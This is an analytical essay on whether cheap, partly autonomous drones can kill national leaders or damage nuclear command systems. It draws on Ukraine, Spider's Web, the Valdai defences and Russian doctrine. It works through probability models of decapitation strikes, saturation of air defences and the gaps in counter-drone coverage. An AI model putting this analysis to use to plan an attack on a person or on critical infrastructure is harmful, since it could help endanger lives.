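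A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones now fly to their targets on pre-programmed routes. Flying a pre-programmed route does not show that a drone chooses its own target. The same source said that people still actively control some of the drones, "specifically those targeting high-value objectives". If that is right, Ukraine keeps a human in charge of strikes on the targets it cares about most, which would surely include an enemy leader.

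It is harder to say how much autonomy has changed the war. Axe thinks AI-assisted mid-range drones may prove decisive, and Channel 4 News' *How drones and AI are turning the tide in Ukraine war* gives AI much of the credit for Ukraine's recent gains. But it also quotes Zelenskyy saying in April that Ukraine had contracted for five times more mid-range strike capability than in the previous year. A fivefold increase in purchases would produce many more hits even if the software had not improved. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a podcast excerpt from the London defence institute, an analyst attributes the faltering of Russia's attacks partly to improved use of drones, but much more to Ukraine's better integration of drones with infantry and artillery.

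### One person among many

All these figures are for strikes on vehicles, trenches and soldiers. A drone attacking a supply road can hit any enemy truck, but a decapitation strike has to hit one known individual. The recognition software commonly used in Ukraine can label someone as a person or a soldier, but it would put a president, a bodyguard and a caterer in the same category.

To tell one person from another, a drone would need to recognise faces or other personal features, such as body shape or the way someone walks. Several organisations have worked on this, mostly for surveillance. In 2022 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, launched a programme called BRIAR to identify people at long range from drones and towers. In 2023 it emerged that the US Air Force had hired the software company RealNetworks to adapt its face recognition for a small drone used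 by special forces. The Turkish manufacturer STM has said that its Kargu attack drone has face recognition, but this is the company's own description of its product rather than a test result.

Published tests suggest that recognizing faces from a drone is difficult. In 2015 the computer scientists Hwai-Jung Hsu and Kuan-Ta Chen tried two commercial face recognition services on pictures taken from a drone's viewpoint, and found that the services performed worse as the distance grew and the camera looked down more steeply. The software has improved enormously since then, but distance and steep angles still reduce the information in an image, and a small drone can carry only a small computer.

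Crowds make the problem worse. To use invented numbers, suppose a system recognises the right person 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches a stranger 1 percent of the time. At an event with 200 other people, it would flag two strangers on average, so fewer than one in three of its matches would be correct. An attacker who didn't care about killing bystanders might accept that error rate, but would then probably miss the target and lose the advantage of surprise.

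A human pilot with a working video link can often recognise a leader by sight, or already knows who is supposed to be on the stage. The autonomy that matters most for leaders today is therefore probably terminal guidance, in which a person identifies the target and the software only has to keep it in view. Weapons that choose their own targets cause more alarm, but they are currently better suited to attacking a road full of trucks.

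### Four chances multiplied together

How much would such guidance help an attacker? For an attempt on a leader's life to succeed, the attacker must know the location, the leader must actually be there and exposed, a drone must get through, and the hit must kill. The chance of success is the product of the four probabilities, where each assumes that the earlier conditions have been met:

P(success) = P(location known) × P(there and exposed) × P(drone gets through) × P(hit kills)

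The figures in this table are invented and describe no real leader or weapon.

| Case | Location known | There and exposed | Drone gets through | Hit kills | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | about 4% |
| Better autonomy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 9% |
| Better intelligence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | about 11% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 25% |
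| Perfect drone, same intelligence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15% |

Autonomy more than doubles the attacker's chance of success here, from 4 to 9 percent, but the attempt still usually fails. Adding better intelligence then raises the chance to 25 percent. Intelligence adds 16 percentage points in this sequence and autonomy only 5, but the size of that gap depends on the order, because each adds more points when the attacker already has the other. If the attacker improves its intelligence first, the chance rises from 4 to 11 percent, and autonomy then adds 14 points. In either order, autonomy multiplies the chance by 2.25 and intelligence by about 2.7.

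The last row is a better test of whether autonomy is decisive. Even a drone that always gets through and always kills succeeds only 15 percent of the time if the attacker rarely knows where the leader is. Autonomy can decide the outcome only when the attacker has mostly worked out how to find the leader, as Israel had with Khamenei, and a state with an air force then has other weapons to choose from.

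The attacks since 2018 fit this account fairly well. Better software would have changed nothing in Moscow or Caesarea, because the leader was away. In Baghdad, the drones got through but did not kill the leader. The only specific report of a failure that terminal guidance might prevent comes from Caracas, where guards reportedly jammed one drone.

Battlefield hit rates do not fit directly into this model. CSIS's figure of 70 to 80 percent combines getting through defences with hitting something, and it comes from attacks on front-line targets. A leader's residence may have better defences than a trench, or much worse ones if it is far from any war. A drone that hits within a reasonable radius of its target may disable a truck but leave a person behind a thick wall unharmed. The value of 0.9 in the table is therefore a high estimate for the drone.

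When a leader appears outdoors at an announced time, the first two probabilities are already close to 1, so anything that helps drones get through raises the danger almost in proportion. Bodyguards can lower those probabilities again by keeping movements secret or moving an event indoors, and better drone software cannot make up for the target's absence.

Autonomy may also increase the number of attempts, because more groups can try if people can learn to use a guided drone in a day. Ten independent attempts with a 4 percent chance each would give roughly a one in three chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts would not be independent, since after the first failure the guards would tighten security and the leader would probably go out less. But the developers would also learn from each failure, and they are improving their software quickly. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading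 decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

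## Can leaders be defended at a bearable cost?

A government can do little about an attacker's software, but it can lower the chance that a drone gets through. Governments usually combine several kinds of defence, called layers, so that one may stop a drone that another has missed.

### The layers and their limits

Almost every layer of defence depends on detection. Radars, cameras, microphones and radio receivers can all pick up drones, but a small one looks much like a bird on radar, and a low-flying Shahed may stay below the horizon until it is close. In *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (Neuman and Lonsdorf, 2026), the missile defence specialist Thomas Karako says such drones are hard to see but not especially hard to kill once seen. CSIS credits Ukraine's high interception rate partly to a shared, tablet-based digital map that links microphones, jammers and mobile gun teams.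 Sensors have no cost per shot, but they must cover every direction all the time.

Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link or satellite signals, and spoofing feeds it a false position. Each use costs little more than the electricity. Neither works well against a drone that needs no radio or satellite signal. About 10 percent of Ukraine's drone production now uses a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, and the Russian share may be 15 to 30 percent in some sectors, according to *Counter-UAS*, a survey of Western defences by the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. In a city, a jammed drone could also hit people or buildings when it comes down.

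A heavy machine-gun round costs a few dollars, but guns have a short range, so each protects a small area, and rounds that miss fall on whatever is below. Ukraine mounts machine guns on trucks and has put one on a light transport aircraft. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Neuman and Lonsdorf that American bases in the Gulf lacked this last layer of defense when Iran attacked them.

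Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that hunt other drones. Ukraine's Sting reportedly stops more than 85 percent of its targets (Arab News, *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?*, 2026). Interceptors fly at around 300 km/h and need skilled pilots, whose supply is the main limit. Developers want terminal guidance software to steer the final approach, so the software that helps an attacker may also help the defender.

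Guided missiles have a much longer range and can stop aircraft and ballistic missiles as well as drones, but they are expensive and slow to build. Fighter aircraft can use guided rockets as a cheaper compromise, though Inside Unmanned Systems reports that demand has already strained supply.

Lasers heat a drone until it fails and cost a few dollars a shot. Rain, fog, dust and smoke scatter the beam, and one American army laser had unsatisfactory results in the Middle East, according to media reports. Two mishaps with a new laser in Texas temporarily closed airspace in 2026 because federal agencies had not coordinated its use. High-power microwaves disable the electronics of several drones at once, whether or not the drones use a radio link. One American system defeated 49 drones in a single engagement in August 2025, but that was a demonstration, and a city centre would be harder to defend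 because it is full of other electronics.

Nets, cables, walls and bunkers can protect a leader without detecting drones or shooting them down. In February 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance encouraging more use of nets and cables at important sites. But these barriers protect only the people behind them. A net can cover a courtyard but not a parade route, and a bunker works only while the leader stays inside.

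### What each shot costs

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost:

cost-exchange ratio = cost of the interceptors used ÷ cost of the drone stopped

The best-known example comes from the war that began with the strikes on Iran's leadership in February 2026. Iran sent waves of Shaheds against the Gulf states, which fired Patriot missiles at some of the drones. A Patriot interceptor now costs more than $4 million, according to Arab News. About a year earlier, CSIS had put the price at over $3 million. At $4 million, an interceptor costs about 114 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed.

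The table assumes that one shot is enough.

| Defensive weapon | Approximate cost per shot | Ratio against a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4 million | 114 to 1 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1 million | 29 to 1 |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 to 1 |
| APKWS guided rocket | $35,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Merops interceptor drone | $10,000–15,000 | 0.3–0.4 to 1 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.07 to 1 |
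| Laser | $3.50–5 | about 0.0001 to 1 |

These prices are all approximate. Estimates for the Shahed run from $20,000 to $50,000, so a Patriot interceptor costs between 80 and 200 times as much as the drone. Al Majalla's *Drones vs interceptors* prices the Sting at $2,000 to $2,500, while Arab News gives $2,000 to $4,000. The laser figures come from reports and manufacturers' claims, and leave out the price of the laser. The Patriot ratio also leaves out radars, crews and launchers, and a Patriot battery costs about $1.5 billion.

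Misses raise the cost. If a $2,500 interceptor succeeds 85 percent of the time, stopping a drone costs about $2,900 on average, and the ratio of defense cost to drone cost is still only 0.08 to 1. Firing two Patriots at every drone doubles the Patriot's ratio to 229 to 1.

The $2,500 interceptor compares well on cost partly because a Shahed is expensive for a small drone. The same interceptor costs about six times as much as a $400 FPV drone. Guards at a rally have to worry about both kinds of drone, so the Gulf figures make their problem look easier than it is.

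Defenders can run out of interceptors long before they run out of money. By some estimates, they used more than 800 American-made interceptors in three days of the war with Iran. CSIS put production of the Patriot's PAC-3 missile at 48 a month, after an increase. The 800 included other types, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but at that rate of use a war can quickly empty a stockpile. By contrast, a dozen Ukrainian manufacturers can together build almost 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to a Telegraph report that Arab News cites.

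### Why a good defence still leaks

The United Arab Emirates tracked 689 drones in the opening days of the war and intercepted 645 of them, or 94 percent. Later totals are less useful for calculating an interception rate. By 16 March the defence ministry said it had "engaged" 1,627 drones, but it may not have shot them all down. News reports often treat such totals as interceptions. Ukraine claims to stop about 90 percent of Shaheds. That fits the CSIS hit rate of under one in ten, but the drones CSIS counted as not hitting include some that failed without being shot down.

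Even a defence somewhat better than these will probably let something through if the attack is large. Suppose each drone has the same chance *q* of leaking through, and that what happens to one does not affect the others. The chance that at least one of *n* drones gets through is then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Chance that each drone leaks | At least one of 10 gets through | At least one of 50 gets through |
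|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |

To keep the chance that any drone gets through a fifty-drone attack below 5 percent, the defender would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. Israel claims to have stopped drones at about this rate. Its military said that none of the roughly 170 drones Iran launched in April 2024 reached Israeli territory, and it claimed to have stopped more than 99 percent of about 1,000 drones in June 2025. But drones from Iran take hours to reach Israel, which gives the Israeli air force and Israel's allies time to shoot them down. The defenders of a leader attacked from nearby would not have hours of warning.

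The assumption of independence is only partly realistic, because drones in the same attack usually face the same radar, crew and weather, and so tend to succeed or fail together. A defence might let through 1 percent of drones on nine days out of ten and 41 percent on the tenth, perhaps because a radar has broken down. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of fifty gets through is about 46 percent, compared with 92 percent if drones succeed or fail independently. On the bad day, however, about twenty get through.

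A large attack can also exhaust a defence. A site with twenty interceptors ready to fire cannot stop fifty drones with them, even if every interceptor hits. According to CSIS, Russia uses Shaheds as much to saturate air defences as to hit targets, and often launches decoys with them. American commanders gave the same warning about Iran's drones in March 2026, Arab News reports. When a defence is saturated, a larger share of drones gets through in an attack of fifty than in an attack of ten, so the 92 percent figure is too low. The formula is therefore best used to show that interception rates of 90 or 95 percent are not close to safe, rather than to forecast a particular attack.

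Layers of defense also help less when they share a sensor. If two layers each stop 80 percent of drones and fail independently, only 4 percent get past both. But if both rely on a radar that misses 10 percent of drones, those drones get through along with 4 percent of the rest, for a total of nearly 14 percent. Buying a third weapon that uses the same radar would help much less than buying a different kind of sensor.

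A drone that gets through air defences may still not kill a leader. Most hit a building, a fuel tank or nothing important. By 23 March the Emirates had counted almost 2,200 Iranian drones and missiles, and the attacks had killed eight people there. But in the first days of the war a single Iranian drone hit an American military operations centre in Kuwait and killed six service members, even though the region was full of expensive air defences.

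### Does the cost ratio measure the right thing?

Peter Mitchell, an American air defence officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, that people who quote these ratios often make the wrong comparison. He thinks the price of an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents, not with the price of the drone it destroys. A $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer and the sailors aboard. He adds that strong defences also deter enemy bombers from attacking at all, and the ratios leave out attacks that never happen.

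Mitchell calls using a Patriot missile against a $500 drone unsustainable and wants more cheap layers of defense. But he mainly fears that talk of cost curves will lead governments to neglect the expensive missiles, which have no cheap substitute against ballistic missiles.

His argument applies strongly to a head of government. An interceptor is worth firing if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its price. A $4 million missile that lowers the chance of a president's death by one percentage point is therefore worth firing if that death would cost the country more than $400 million. Most governments would surely put the figure far higher, so the drone's low price is not a good reason to hold fire.

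Defense is harder to sustain when the attacker can try again. A missile fired tonight can't be used tomorrow, so firing it also gives up the protection it would have provided later. At a cost ratio of 114 to 1, an attacker may be able to keep attacking until the defender runs short of missiles. The value of the drone's target therefore determines whether a shot is worth taking, but the cost ratio affects how long the defender can keep firing.

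Deterrence is harder to judge. An attacker who would lose only a few drones, with the pilot safe elsewhere, has much less reason to avoid a well-defended site than an air force that might lose expensive bombers and trained crews. When no attack comes, it is also easy to credit the defence with preventing one that no enemy had planned.

### The towers around Valdai

Russia's air defences around Vladimir Putin's Valdai residence show how heavily a state can defend one place. Mark Krutov, a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian service, has tracked their growth in satellite images. The first Pantsir, a short-range system that combines guns and missiles, appeared there in January 2023 and the second in July 2024, according to Meduza's *Russia builds 27 air defense positions around Putin’s residence* (2026). By August 2025 there were at least 12. About 60 such systems then protected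 the Moscow region and its more than 20 million people, as The Moscow Times reported in *Air Defenses Surround Putin Residence Where Rumored Girlfriend, Sons Live* (2025).

Krutov counted 27 positions in April 2026, 26 for Pantsirs and one for the long-range S-400. His October report, *Вокруг резиденции Путина построили еще 16 башен ПВО*, found another 16 towers and put the total within 50 km of the residence above 50. The build-up was therefore well under way before Russia alleged in December 2025 that Ukraine had attacked the estate, though it has gone much faster since.

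The towers are built to raise radar and launchers above the trees, but a tower's appearance in the pictures doesn't prove that it is armed. In April, only some of the new ones had their missile systems. Some towers may also serve purposes other than protecting Putin. The new ring passes through the Khotilovo airfield, which he uses, and covers a secret biological laboratory, according to The Insider's *Russia builds 16 more air defense towers around Putin’s Valdai residence* (2026).

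Even so, such towers are heavily concentrated around Moscow and Valdai. An open-source analyst cited in Meduza's *RFE/RL* (2026) counted about 177 in all of Russia, with about 98 in and around Moscow and about 50 near Valdai. RFE/RL found 33 air defence positions around the drone factories at Alabuga. The three local figures add up to more than 177, so the counts must use different definitions, and percentages based on them are rough. But the wooded estate near Valdai, which has only a few residents, seems to have more air defences than Alabuga, one of Russia's most important arms plants.

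Fifty Pantsirs would cost about $750 million at the commonly quoted price of about $15 million each, excluding missiles and crews. Russia can afford that. The larger problem may be that these systems are unavailable to protect other targets, such as the Russian oil facilities that Ukrainian drones have been hitting throughout the war. The Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi made this criticism when there were only 12 sites, in *Russian Air Defense Shields Putin’s Valdai Residence Over Oil Refineries*.

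A remote, permanent residence is about the easiest place to defend. The guards know the ground, few civilians live nearby, and the state can close the airspace for years. Distance also gives several layers of defense a chance to fire, since a Shahed flying at about 180 km/h takes roughly 17 minutes to cross the last 50 km.

### A leader on the road and a government at work

A travelling leader loses most of these advantages. The defenders have to bring their equipment, operate it around buildings and civil aircraft, and accept that anything they shoot down may fall on a crowd. A small drone launched 2 km away and flying at 100 km/h arrives in a little over a minute. Washington Examiner's *NORTHCOM tests new counter-drone technology for defense of US homeland* notes that Spider's Web and Israel's use of drones launched inside Iran in June 2025 showed how hard it is to intercept drones that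 start near their targets.

Governments can protect a planned event. *Catching up on the Pentagon's latest drone moves* (Brest, 2026) reports that the FBI intercepted more than 300 unauthorised drones across the United States in about the first week and a half of the 2026 football World Cup. Some may have belonged to careless hobbyists rather than attackers, but the interceptions show that the equipment works when the authorities know the time and place months ahead.

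Without that notice, the United States can offer much less protection. Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, the deputy commander of US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland, took questions at a conference in Huntsville, Alabama, on 13 August 2026. He was asked whether NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had the sensors, legal authority and speed of decision to respond to a swarm of cheap drones launched inside or near the country. He answered "No", as 256 Today's *‘We are ill-equipped’: NORTHCOM warns of homeland drone threat* reports.

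Jarrard then explained that, depending on where the swarm attacked, the military might have no sensors there and nothing to shoot the drones down with. His command has mobile counter-drone kits, but in the spring it had only one, with a team of 11 soldiers, according to SOFX's *NORTHCOM’s only counter-drone kit defeated drones over strategic base*. More were due soon after. A base commander has to request a kit and wait for it, so it would arrive too late for a surprise attack, as Altman points out in *U.S. Not Prepared To Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland* (2026).

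His answer was about the whole country, not the White House. The Secret Service protects the president with its own equipment, keeps the details secret and may be far better prepared. A general also has reason to stress gaps while the Pentagon is asking Congress for $21 billion for drone defences, munitions and related equipment, which DefenseScoop's *Top Northcom general adds to drumbeat of warnings about weak drone defenses* describes as a record request. But it is embarrassing for an officer to admit that he cannot do his job, and other counter-drone work at the time supports his answer. In late September Northern Command was still preparing its first counter-drone demonstration in an urban area (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). In November the Department of Homeland Security was still testing new weapons, mainly ones that physically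 hit the drone (Brest, 2026, *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options*).

Money alone will not remove the difficulty, because part of it is legal and practical. Most American bases and offices lie under airspace that civilians also use. DroneXL observes that someone has to determine who else is flying there and where the wreckage will land. The general who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force has said each site needs its own mix of equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *Leaders highlight collaboration in tackling emerging drone threats*. That makes it hard to buy one solution in bulk.

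Defending a whole government is harder still. Eighteen officials are in the line of succession to the American president, and giving each of them fifty towers would take 900, about five times as many as the analyst counted in all of Russia. Nobody would attempt this. Housing several officials on one guarded base or in one building would cost less per person, but it would also make it less likely that some survive, because one attack could hit them all, as happened to the Houthi cabinet in August 2025.

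### The price of hiding

Keeping a leader indoors at an undisclosed address, with few visitors, is much cheaper. The drawbacks are mostly political and don't appear in any defence budget.

Elected leaders need to be seen. On the second day of the Russian invasion in February 2022, Volodymyr Zelenskyy filmed himself with his closest aides on a street in central Kyiv to show that he had not fled. A bodyguard would have told him to stay inside because going out was dangerous, but the video probably did more for Ukrainian morale than any speech from a bunker could have. When guards move a rally indoors or cancel a visit, they can point to the risk they have avoided, while the support or trust the leader has lost is hard to measure.

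A less obvious harm is that protected leaders meet fewer people. Everyone invited to see a leader learns where that leader will be, so security staff have reason to shorten the list, and those who stay on it tend to be old and trusted colleagues. Putin's isolation during the Covid pandemic gives some idea of the effect, although he was avoiding infection, not attack. He made many visitors quarantine first and sat at the far end of a very long table from others. Some analysts think this narrowed the advice he heard before he invaded Ukraine, though he may well have invaded anyway.

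The clearest evidence that hiding leaves a leader less well informed comes from leaders who feared a strike. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had used a telephone only twice since 1990 because he feared a call would reveal his location. He depended on messengers and on subordinates who often lied to him, though they lied mainly because they feared him. During Israel's attacks in June 2025, The New York Times reported that Ali Khamenei had moved to a bunker, stopped using electronic communications and spoke to his commanders mostly through one trusted aide. Relaying messages this way slows both a leader's orders and any reports that those orders were mistaken.

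Hiding does not always work either. Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, rarely appeared in public for 18 years and addressed his followers mostly by video. Israel found him in an underground headquarters in September 2024 and killed him with heavy bombs. A bunker is a good defense for a leader who fears only drones. But a leader who hides by avoiding telephones, seeing few people and relying on a single messenger is already partly cut off from the armed forces, which is one aim of a decapitation strike.

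## Can cheap drones reach nuclear forces and the systems that control them?

Unlike a leader, bombers, radars and radio antennas cannot operate from inside a bunker. A bomber needs a runway, and a radar needs an open view of the sky. Ukraine has used drones to attack bombers and radars inside Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 FPV drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases. Planning took more than 18 months, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in ordinary cargo trucks, whose Russian drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. The agents had all left Russia before the launch.

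The drones struck four bases. Dyagilevo and Ivanovo are roughly 470 and 700 km from Ukraine, Olenya is about 1,900 km away in the Arctic, and Belaya is more than 4,000 km away in Siberia. No earlier Ukrainian attack had come near Belaya. The drones needed little range because the trucks carried them nearly all the way. Russia's defence ministry also mentioned an attack in the Amur region, on the Chinese border, but CSIS found no confirmed damage there.

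Pilots outside Russia steered the drones by remote control. When a pilot briefly lost the signal, autopilot software kept the drone on its path, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Accounts differ on how much the software did in the last seconds before impact. The first CSIS paper says AI probably helped the pilots aim, but that nobody has publicly confirmed a strike in which the software acted alone. A second CSIS paper, *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, says the drones "independently located and struck targets" but gives no evidence, so the first paper's more cautious account seems safer. That account also fits Ukraine's claim that the drones relied on AI when they lost their signal, which is closer to terminal guidance than to an autonomous weapon.

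At $600 to $1,000 each, the 117 drones cost no more than about $117,000 in total. That figure excludes a year and a half of work by an intelligence service, which surely cost more.

### How many aircraft Russia lost

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, and Zelenskyy said half of them were beyond repair. A senior NATO official estimated that 40 or more were damaged but only 10 to 13 destroyed (European Pravda, *NATO estimates 40 Russian aircraft hit*, 2025; Meduza, *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13*, 2025). American officials said Ukraine had hit fewer planes than it estimated (Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). A German general estimated that the strike damaged 10% of Russia's strategic bombers (StratNews Global, *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia’s Strategic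 Bombers*). The Polish research institute OSW counted only what it could confirm from video and satellite pictures (*Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation. Day 1196 of the war*).

| Who made the estimate | Hit or damaged | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 | "at least 13" to about 20 |
| NATO official | at least 40 | 10–13 |
| American officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| German general | more than a dozen | no figure |
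| OSW, from images | 12 bombers and a transport aircraft, including those destroyed | no separate figure |
| Russia | several | no figure |

Estimates of aircraft destroyed vary much less than estimates of aircraft hit, probably because splinter holes in a wing are harder to see in a satellite picture than a burnt-out bomber. NATO and the United States both put the number destroyed at roughly ten, but they may well have used the same intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. European Pravda's report of the NATO briefing lists 20 Tu-22 bombers among the damaged aircraft, while Meduza's lists 12.

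Ukraine also claimed to have put 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers out of action. CSIS puts the bomber fleet at 126, so the 12 bombers in OSW's count are a little under 10 percent of it, which is also the German figure. Russia no longer makes either of the two types that Ukraine hit, so it cannot easily replace them. But some of the aircraft at Belaya may not have been in working order, and OSW expected little effect on Russia's raids, which seldom use more than about a dozen bombers at once.

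### Why a leader is a harder target than a bomber

A parked bomber is about the easiest valuable target in any armed force. It is bigger than most houses and stands in the open, at a base anyone can find on commercial satellite images. Ukraine could spend 18 months preparing its attack because the bases would not move, and if one bomber was away that day, others would still be there. Chatham House points out that NATO countries also leave expensive equipment outdoors in a few well-known places.

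Ukraine could also waste many drones and still succeed. By its own count, it used about three drones for each aircraft it hit. By NATO's count, it used between nine and twelve for each aircraft it destroyed.

A leader moves about and is seldom in view, and attackers have no substitute target nearby if the leader changes plans. Guards would take the leader indoors after the first explosion, whereas the crews at Olenya could do little to protect a row of fuelled bombers. The first two probabilities in the earlier formula for an attack on a leader would have been close to 1 for the bombers.

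Spider's Web is relevant to leaders' safety in one respect, because being far from the border no longer puts a capital out of reach of short-range drones.

### Which parts of a command system are exposed

Drones could attack both the bombers that carry nuclear weapons and the system that commands them. A small drone can seriously damage some parts of that system but do almost no harm to others.

| Part of the system | Where it usually is | What a small drone could plausibly do |
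|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Moving between guarded places, some of them underground | Kill someone in the open, but do little to a person in a bunker |
| Early-warning radars | Above ground, large and fixed | Put one out of action for a long time |
| Command aircraft | On an airfield, or in the air during a crisis | Damage one on the ground, but not catch one in flight |
| Communications | Antennas and satellite ground stations, buried cables, relay aircraft, satellites | Break one link, but rarely all of them |
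| Launch crews | In buried control posts, in submarines or with mobile launchers | Threaten the crew of a mobile launcher, but hardly anyone underground or at sea |

*Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative article on what Spider's Web means for China, makes a similar distinction. It argues that drones are unlikely to destroy hardened silos but that fixed radars and satellite ground stations are vulnerable. Chinese writers have debated for years whether drones can threaten nuclear forces. In 2021, analysts at the Chinese army's newspaper wrote that drone swarms could attack mobile missile launchers and their support equipment. Chinese academics replied that the launchers' remote locations would limit such attacks.

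Foreign Affairs has described some of the aircraft that Ukraine damaged as serving nuclear command and control, presumably meaning the A-50s at Ivanovo. CSIS describes the A-50 as a flying radar that spots aircraft and missiles and directs fighters. That makes it valuable in the war over Ukraine, but it is a different job from relaying a launch order. The American aircraft that relays launch orders is the E-6B, which took part in a nuclear command exercise that began on 22 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* (2026). Such aircraft exist because planners expected to lose command posts on the ground, but they are as vulnerable as bombers when parked on an airfield.

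Duplication is the main protection for communications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order can travel by five separate routes and an attacker has an even chance of cutting each one. The chance of cutting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The real chance would be higher if several routes shared a building or power supply. With only two routes, the chance of losing both would be 25 percent. A few drones are therefore a greater threat to small nuclear powers than to the United States or Russia.

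Warning systems need duplication for another reason. With several sensors, operators can check an alarm from one against the others.

### The strikes on Russia's early-warning radars

A year before Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked two radar sites that Russia relies on to detect incoming ballistic missiles. Drones struck the site at Armavir, east of Crimea, on about 22 May 2024 and damaged at least one of its two radars, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). Days later Ukraine attacked a site at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite pictures showed signs of fire around the radar there but no damage to it.

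Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces and weapons. The nuclear policy expert James Acton concluded from his calculations that this was mostly implausible. Because of the curve of the earth, the Armavir radar could help to detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and it would detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. The Orsk radar faces the Middle East and western China. American officials also believed the sites played no part in the war, and Washington formally told Kyiv of its concern.

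Radar arrays are delicate, so slight damage can disable one for a long time, as The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) explains. The article also raises the problem of false alarms, which operators can catch by comparing two radars that cover the same area. As an invented example, suppose each radar gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, independently of the other. Operators who trust an alarm only when both radars agree will believe a false one about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, but if they lose one radar and trust the other, they will believe a false alarm every few months.

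Losing part of Armavir still left Russia with other radars and some warning satellites. But a country that loses a warning radar is less able to detect incoming missiles and has reason to suspect that someone wanted to blind it. Drone attacks on these radars could therefore make a mistaken launch somewhat more likely, even if they kill no one and hit no weapons.

### What Russia had threatened, and what it did

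Russia revised its nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, between the radar strikes and Spider's Web. The previous version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

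The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) also lists unmanned combat vehicles among the dangers that nuclear weapons are supposed to deter. One of its conditions for nuclear use is reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed Russia's border. Another is an attack on critically important state or military sites whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

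Read literally, the border condition does not fit Spider's Web, because the drones crossed the border as cargo and took off inside Russia. CSIS concludes that the attack met the condition on critical sites. That is a natural reading, but one could argue that losing a dozen bombers would not have disrupted a nuclear response. The document also leaves plenty of room for restraint. Its conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it, the president decides, and uncertainty about Russia's reaction is one of its stated principles.

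In the end, Russia made no visible changes to its nuclear forces. Kremlin officials said little at first. Putin told Trump by phone that Russia would respond, and a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation. Russia then attacked Kyiv with about 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional.

CSIS finds that Moscow has reacted more harshly to Ukrainian attacks when it believed the West had helped. Its response was mild when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023. But Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical" response after the radar strikes, for which he blamed the United States, and in November 2024, after Ukraine had fired Western missiles into Russia, Moscow launched an intermediate-range missile at Ukraine that can carry nuclear warheads. With so few cases, the pattern may be partly chance. If it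 is real, Russia's response depends at least as much on who it believes is behind an attack as on what the attack destroys.

### Did deterrence fail?

In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026, republished by the website Kritik Bakış), former American arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller argues that nuclear threats failed to protect Russia's strategic forces. Moscow had warned that a conventional attack on them could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked them anyway, and Russia did not carry out the threat. She thinks deterrence also failed when Iran fired at Israel, including at its Dimona reactor in March 2026, although Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons, and when India and Pakistan, which both have them, fought in May 2025. In her view, a threat that a government keeps failing to carry out either stops frightening anyone or puts the government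 under unbearable pressure to act on it. She would rather see nuclear states spend money on protecting their bases.

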